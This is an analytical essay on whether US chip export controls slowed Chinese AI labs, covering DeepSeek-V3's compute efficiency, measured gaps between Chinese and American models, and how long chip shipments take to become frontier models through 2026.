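A lag of this length was normal. On Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

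Some comparisons made China look closer than that. Scientific American, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, writes that the best Chinese models trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test in 2023, but that the American lead in quality had since disappeared. By late 2024, however, MMLU no longer separated the best models well. V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on it but far apart on the harder GPQA science test.

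### An eleventh of Llama's computing

V3 attracted attention mainly because it needed so little computing power. It did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, and Tony (2025) reports in *Inside DeepSeek-V3* that it beat the Meta model on benchmarks generally.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
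| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |

DeepSeek used fewer GPU-hours than Meta almost entirely because of its mixture-of-experts design. The ratio between the two companies' compute is nearly the same as the ratio between their GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's H800s did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s, though the comparison slightly favors the H800 because DeepSeek trained in 8-bit precision.

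Allen argues that savings like these continued an existing trend. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3 would account for only a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency. But Meta had chosen not to use a mixture-of-experts design, so Llama was easy to beat on efficiency.

GPT-4 is a better comparison. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its estimated training compute. Based on the trend, a model equal to GPT-4 would have needed about a seventh by then. V3 was stronger than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but by far less than a factor of eleven.

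### The argument that the controls failed

The simplest argument that the controls failed compares their result with their stated aim. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom Tony quotes, recalled that the US Commerce Secretary had described the goal as preventing China from training frontier models. Triolo thought the controls were probably not working by that standard.

Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnect, drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. Xu thought that V3 was very good but not at the frontier, and that the controls were largely achieving their two aims, to slow China down and to keep it from advancing with America's best technology. The claim about the second aim is hard to reconcile with V3, since DeepSeek trained it on American chips that matched the AI computing speed of the best ones on sale in 2023.

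Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, went further than Triolo and argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Some evidence supports this. Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek studied new designs to build stronger models with limited resources, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Tony cites a calculation that DeepSeek got about 60 percent more training out of each H800-hour with V3 than with V2 seven months earlier, measuring training as active parameters multiplied by tokens. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI also said that having few GPUs had led his company to focus on efficiency.

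But laboratories with no shortage of chips were working on the same methods. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters and used about 97 billion of them per token. Tony reports that it needed a third of the energy that GPT-3 did. High-Flyer was cutting its computing costs before the controls existed, as its half-price A100 cluster shows. The controls may have made efficiency more urgent for DeepSeek, but every AI company already had a strong financial reason to pursue it.

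Even if the controls spurred DeepSeek's research, China was not the only beneficiary, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could apply them on far more chips. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers, wrote in ChinaTalk a week after DeepSeek released R1 that any gain in efficiency has two effects. A laboratory with few chips can build more capable models than it could before, and a laboratory with many chips can build models that are better still.

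### The argument that the controls had not yet taken effect

Allen and others reply that V3 is a product of the period before the 2023 rule, when Nvidia could still sell H800s to China. CSIS therefore attributes much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the 2022 rule. Heim and Huang write that real restrictions began only in October 2023, and that hardware controls take effect after a delay because data centres keep using the chips they already have.

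If DeepSeek took 14 to 21 months to turn its H800s into V3, a ban that began in October 2023 could hardly have prevented a model released in December 2024. The same applies to V2 and, if Tencent used its stockpile, to Hunyuan-Large. Both sides can agree that the 2022 rule failed to prevent these models, so their disagreement is about the 2023 rule.

The Washington think tank IFP partly blames enforcement. A separate provision bars exports of many chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and IFP thinks V3's cluster probably violated it. If so, stricter enforcement might have stopped DeepSeek from assembling the cluster even while sales of individual H800s were legal.

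Allen adds that V3 cannot show how much better Chinese models would have been without controls. He notes in the CSIS report that leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American companies before the restrictions, and thinks China might be ahead without them. That is speculation, but the 2023 rule blocked billions of dollars' worth of orders, so a large effect is plausible.

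The controls may also have helped American laboratories directly. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it did not sell to China went to other customers. A test of a Chinese model would not show this benefit.

### Were a few thousand chips enough?

V3 was trained on a cluster of only about 2,000 chips, which weakens the argument about delay. A laboratory could probably get that many long after a ban by buying them from another Chinese company, renting them abroad or using smugglers.

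Heim and Huang accept that export controls cannot easily stop any single training run. They expect the controls to mainly affect everything else a laboratory does with its chips. They write that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing to run models for users, and that the same chips produce artificial training data for later models. DeepSeek may also have needed many more chips to discover its efficient methods than to use them, because most experiments fail.

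DeepSeek did run short of chips when users arrived. After R1 became popular in January 2025, its service suffered outages and it stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of chips is far more likely. OpenAI was serving about 400 million people a week at around that time. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories might pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. A company can only collect that feedback if it has enough chips to serve those users.

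In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which reached the level of GPT-4o despite the shortage, though the shortage may have kept the company from building a better model.

In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones for the same result. In ChinaTalk's translation, he attributes one factor of two to model design and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data. Better chips would have made the extra computing easier to obtain, but they would not have removed the need for it. The estimate is therefore not a measure of the ban's effect, although it is often used as one. CSIS, for instance, presents a penalty of two to four times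 as the result of using H800s in place of H100s.

By July 2026 DeepSeek's position had not changed much in relative terms. The roughly 20,000 GPUs that Liang reported to investors that month were a tenth of what xAI had in one data centre in early 2025.

### Has the gap widened?

The argument about delay can be tested against later events. Heim and Huang expected the controls to matter when Chinese companies had to replace or expand data centres built before the restrictions, especially if the next models needed 100,000 chips. American companies could buy newer chips in the meantime, so Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Based on Epoch AI's median for how long a chip design stays in frontier training, Hopper chips would have dropped out of use there in about February 2026, so any large effect should have started to show by now.

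Several groups have measured the gap more than once. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open-weight model, which anyone can download, and counts the days since a closed American model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 days had passed since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until another open-weight model scores higher.

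Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar comparisons using its own index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), compares Chinese and American models directly in five fields, including mathematics, science and software engineering.

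| Measurement | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, all-round ability at release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI, all-round ability | about 3 months (October 2025) | about 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (2026) |
| CAISI, five fields | roughly 8 months (usual gap) | about 8 months (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026) |

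Two of these gaps narrowed, one grew by a month and one stayed about the same. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. Unlike the other results, this fits the argument about delay, but Raschka's figures show a larger gap for R1 than for the Kimi models of 2026.

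The choice of tests makes more difference than any of these trends. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The two sets of results largely agree on tests with public questions where the best models already score close to 100 percent. On one set of competition mathematics problems, for example, V4-Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

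*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A laboratory can tune its model for a public test, or the questions can end up in its training data, so the private results are probably closer to the truth and Raschka's figure of three months may be too low.

Hacking is one field where Chinese models have lagged further behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap there at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July. Among other tests, they used a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen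 (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Yet Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability.

Three rows in the table compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Chinese laboratories make most of the leading open-weight models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the leaders in 2024, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Laboratories also release models months apart, so a one-month change in the gap means little. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match a Chinese model with the next American model above it or the next one below it, and the two methods give different gaps.

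The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If American models improve faster than before, a Chinese model that is still eight months behind is further behind in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 rated 460 points above V4-Pro. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

### A wider gap in computing

The controls restrict access to computing power, so their effect should appear in training compute before test scores. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it did.

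| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |

These Chinese models used barely more computing at the end of 2025 than V3 had a year earlier, while the American ones used 14 to 100 times as much. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is an exception, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still less than the estimate for GPT-4.

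A shortage of chips is an obvious explanation, but not the only one. ByteDance's largest cluster of 2023 could have trained a model several times the size of V3 within a few months. Chinese companies may have decided that their chips were more useful for other work, or that a run the size of V3's was good enough. A shortage would help explain such decisions, but the possibility that companies made them means that the effect of the controls can't be inferred from the table alone.

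Even so, the gap in test scores stayed fairly steady. Chinese laboratories could learn from published research and train on the outputs of stronger American models, so they did not need to match every increase in computing power to stay only a few months behind. The controls could therefore have kept China from taking the lead without widening the gap.

### Newer chips spoiled the test

Chinese companies kept getting new chips, some of them legally, whereas the prediction of a widening gap assumed that they would have to rely on an ageing stockpile.

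The largest legal source was the H20, Nvidia's slower Hopper chip. By April 2025, about 1 million H20s were in China and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million, according to IFP. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also puts legal deliveries of Nvidia GPUs in 2024 at about 1 million. It describes most of these as H800s and H20s, but the H800 had needed a licence since October 2023, so nearly all must have been H20s.

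An H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 15 percent of the H800's speed. A million H20s therefore match about 150,000 H100s for training, or two-thirds of the computing power in the stockpile. H20s are much more valuable for answering users' questions, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. IFP calculates that an H20 is 20 percent faster than an H100 at this. Companies could serve their users with H20s and keep their H800s for training, so the H20 helped even laboratories that never trained a model on one.

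The supply was unsteady. According to Blablová and Rahman, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and three months later Nvidia said it would receive licences to resume sales. Legal H200 sales, chips rented abroad and smuggling added to the supply.

Some of the models used to measure the gap in 2026 reflect these newer supplies. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's three-month estimate, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which CAISI tested, both show signs of Blackwell chips, so neither shows what a laboratory could do with chips from 2023. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on another index in October 2026.

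These measurements are evidence against the controls as the United States enforced them. By late 2026, three years after the 2023 rule, the best Chinese models were only about three to eight months behind on general tests. The measurements cannot show whether a ban without H20 sales, rental of chips abroad and large-scale smuggling would have worked better, because China never faced one.

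## How long would a new shipment of chips take to become a frontier model?

An experienced laboratory with a finished data centre would probably release a frontier model 4 to 14 months after receiving a large shipment of chips. If it had to build the data centre first, it would need 7 to 27 months. A company new to large models would need 19 to 32 months, because it would have to hire a team and learn from smaller models first.

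These estimates start when the chips reach the laboratory, and the wait before that can be just as long. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, but the first large deliveries came eight months later.

### Adding up the steps

All figures in the table are in months.

| Step | Experienced, site ready | Experienced, no site | New to large models | Where the numbers come from |
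|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a site and install the chips | – | 4–18 | – | Lower end from xAI; upper end assumed |
| Install and test the chips in a finished site | 1–2 | – | during the next step | Lower end from xAI; upper end assumed |
| Hire a team and release a first model | – | – | 8–11 | GLM-130B, 01.AI and DeepSeek |
| Get from the first model to the frontier run | – | – | 8–12 | DeepSeek; xAI took at least 8 |
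| Final experiments | 0–3 | during construction | during the previous step | Assumed |
| Pre-training | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 | Lower end from DeepSeek-V3; upper end calculated below |
| Post-training, testing and release | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | Lower end from GLM-130B; upper end assumed |
| Total | 4–14 | 7–27 | 19–32 | |

A total is unlikely to fall at either end of its range, because every step would have to go as quickly or as slowly as possible. The midpoints are 9, 17 and about 25 months.

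The first column fits the American cases fairly well. Grok 3 came out six to seven and a half months after xAI received its first racks, and Llama 3.1 405B took between 4 and 16 months. GPT-4 probably took longer than the estimate allows. OpenAI held the finished model for seven months, more than twice the table's maximum for the last step, and a cautious company could do the same.

Preparing the site is the most uncertain step. xAI filled a disused factory with 100,000 GPUs in four months, but few buyers will find a suitable building and enough power that quickly. DeepSeek is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia and wants part of it running by 2028, according to InfoMoney's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026). That is at least 17 months after the article appeared in July 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H200s would need about a seventh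 of a gigawatt, so the table uses 18 months as the upper end.

DeepSeek will also have to adapt its software to a different chip. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The estimates in the table are for Nvidia chips, which Chinese laboratories already know how to use.

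The newcomer's column depends heavily on DeepSeek, which took 24 months from its first hiring to V3. A company without engineers as experienced as High-Flyer's could take longer than 32 months. A newcomer could also fail to produce a frontier model at all.

### 100,000 chips or 10,000

The length of the main run depends on how large a model the laboratory wants to train. The H200 is a Hopper chip with the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Citing the Financial Times, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* puts the US-licensed allowance of each Chinese buyer at up to 100,000 of them. Suppose a company used its full allowance for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1.4 times the estimate for Grok 3. At 35 percent utilisation:

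5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 14.4 million seconds ≈ 167 days

If faults cost a tenth of the time, as they did on ByteDance's cluster in 2023, the run would take about 185 days.

With 10,000 chips, the same run would take ten times as long, or more than four and a half years. A laboratory would train a smaller model instead, because the larger one would be obsolete long before it was finished. In three months, 10,000 H200s could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times as much as DeepSeek used for V3 but less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 3. Whether that is enough for a frontier model depends on how efficient the laboratory's methods are.

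Large shipments rarely arrive all at once, so the measured time also depends on which delivery it is counted from. If 100,000 chips came in ten monthly batches of 10,000, the laboratory could start the run on the first batch and add the others as they arrived. Assuming installation took no time, the run would finish about ten months after the first delivery but only one month after the last. An outsider who knew only one of those dates could conclude that the laboratory was slow or extraordinarily fast, depending on the date.

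### Why past times may mislead

The record leaves out laboratories that bought chips but never finished a model, so the historical times underestimate how long an average buyer would take. They are more useful for predicting when a large group of buyers will produce its first good model, since that model will come from one of the faster buyers.

Some chips never train a frontier model. In 2025 the press reported that many newly built Chinese data centres stood idle. Idle GPUs have no conversion time, so an average that leaves them out makes conversion look faster than it is. A government that approves 100,000 chips can't assume they will all reach a capable laboratory, particularly if the buyers are property developers or local investors who hope to rent them out.

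A chip can also reach a laboratory through an owner with no interest in AI research. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents in which Moonshot rents servers from a company that calls itself a drone distributor on its website. That company had bought the servers from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no relationship with the owner.

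On the other hand, the record overstates the delay between buying chips and building a model, because High-Flyer bought its A100s before ChatGPT's success and before it planned to build a chatbot. Companies that buy chips in 2026 already know what they want them for. The estimates above therefore ignore the two-year lag for the A100s and measure a newcomer's time from its decision to build a language model.

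Laboratories have also become better at this work since 2023. They have more experienced staff, reliable software for large clusters and AI tools that can write much of the code. A newcomer can start from DeepSeek's published design instead of inventing its own. No one has measured how much time these advantages save. If they halved the time a newcomer spends on its two research steps, the total would fall from 19–32 months to about 11–20.

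An experienced laboratory would save much less time. Its longest step is pre-training, which better code can shorten only by raising chip utilisation. AI tools do little to speed up constructing buildings or power lines. The best models have also improved since 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 got near the frontier with a 54-day run on 2,048 H800s. A run of that size in late 2026 would need far more efficient methods than V3's to do the same.

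### The H200s of 2026

The H200 shipments will be the first test of these estimates in which outsiders know roughly when legal chips arrived. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the weeks before 19 August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the two companies take 4 to 14 months from then, their first frontier models trained on these chips would appear between about December 2026 and October 2027.

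The chips arrived late mainly because of the Chinese government. By May the United States had licensed about ten companies, but China's main planning agency reviewed every purchase, and in mid-July a US official told Congress that very few chips had shipped. Counted from the US approval in December 2025, the estimate for an experienced laboratory becomes 12 to 22 months.

Most of the chips are still outside the mainland. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by then, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports because it did not want to depend more on American technology.

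These 600,000 chips have nearly three times the computing power of the entire stockpile of A100s, A800s and H800s. Beijing wants companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the electricity to run the chips. They would need about 840 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. A laboratory waiting for them is delayed by the lack of an import permit or a power supply, not by research or software.

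Demand is high enough that buyers are paying for chips through other routes. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. Small quantities of chips had also come in through intermediaries.

Laboratories may not use all of the approved chips for training, but the government is pushing them to. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. The total might be fewer than 200,000.

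The first models will be hard to link to this shipment unless the companies say which chips they used, because an H200 leaves the same traces in a model as other Hopper chips.

### Models trained on Blackwell

Four Chinese laboratories have released models whose starting values show traces of Blackwell chips, but the dates when they bought the chips are unknown. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity around the end of 2024, so the upper limit on the conversion time is the time from then to a model's release. The lower limit is the length of the main training run, which Unemployment Labs assumes was two to three months for most of these models, plus about a month for post-training and release.

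| Model | Release | Estimated Blackwell GPUs | Possible conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | 3 to 16 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 500–600 | 3 to 18 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 | 3 to 19 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 | 3 to 22 months |

These ranges are consistent with the estimate of 4 to 14 months but too wide to confirm it. They also depend on the assumption that each laboratory trained its model on the type of chip used to set the starting values.

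The release date of a laboratory's last Hopper model can't be used to narrow the ranges, because the laboratory may already have had Blackwells by then. MiniMax and Ant Group each released their first Blackwell model only about two months after their last Hopper one. If the main runs took two to three months, both companies were already training on Blackwells when they released their last Hopper models.

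Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300, a later Blackwell design, first reached customers in about July 2025. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300s, it took at most about 12 months to turn the chips into a model.

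Moonshot resembles the experienced laboratory in the first column. It had released Kimi K2.5 in January, and in March its chief executive gave a talk about new designs and training methods. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) concludes from the talk that K3 followed months of work on these. Moonshot may therefore have needed only to install the chips and start the run. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, which would have shortened post-training.

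The accusation does not give a date for the chips. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also reports the US government's view that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. A rental can begin long after the chips are installed.

The one Blackwell deal with a known date came too late for K3. According to Stan, the disputed documents show that Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). At eight chips per server, that is 256 GPUs, about a tenth of the number K3 probably needed. Moonshot could use these GPUs for experiments, post-training or serving users.

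Serving users can delay the next model. K3 attracted so many people that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers, DIGITIMES reports. A laboratory in that position may use a new shipment to serve its users and start its next training run only when more chips arrive. In July, Moonshot was looking for more Blackwells for a much larger model, Kimi K4, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

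### The rush of November 2026

In early November 2026, Chinese companies tried to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres before the United States could stop them. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reports that the companies feared a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tighter rules on renting chips. Some had contacted data centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering approaching large providers in South-East Asia.

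Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe. It mainly wanted chips to run its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Nvidia was meanwhile limiting such rentals by requiring partners to meet a 51 percent quota of non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

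The companies had very little time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were already finishing the rule on 12 November, the day The Business Times published its story. The US export control office, BIS (2026), announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H200s at about 15,840 each. DeepSeek trained V3 on almost three times as many H800s, which have about the same score per chip. A Chinese laboratory can no longer rent even a cluster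 of V3's size abroad unless the data centre already has the chips or gets them under a licence.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face export restrictions. A laboratory that had a cluster and a tested design on 19 November could finish a 54-day pre-training run like V3's by mid-January, but it could not finish the 167-day run by the deadline. A newcomer that rented its first chips in the rush would barely have started by then.

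The rule should affect models sooner than the 2023 rule did, because a company that rents chips has no stockpile. If foreign data centres stop serving Chinese laboratories in mid-February and post-training takes one to three months, the last models pre-trained there without a licence would come out by about May 2027. Models pre-trained there but released later would suggest that operators had obtained licences or ignored the rule. Laboratories that own Blackwells or H200s in China could keep releasing new models well after May.

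Reserving capacity also did not guarantee getting it. The rule requires licences for most chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia then told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro said they could not ship servers that customers there had already ordered. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. As in October 2023, companies that had ordered chips but not yet received them lost the most.
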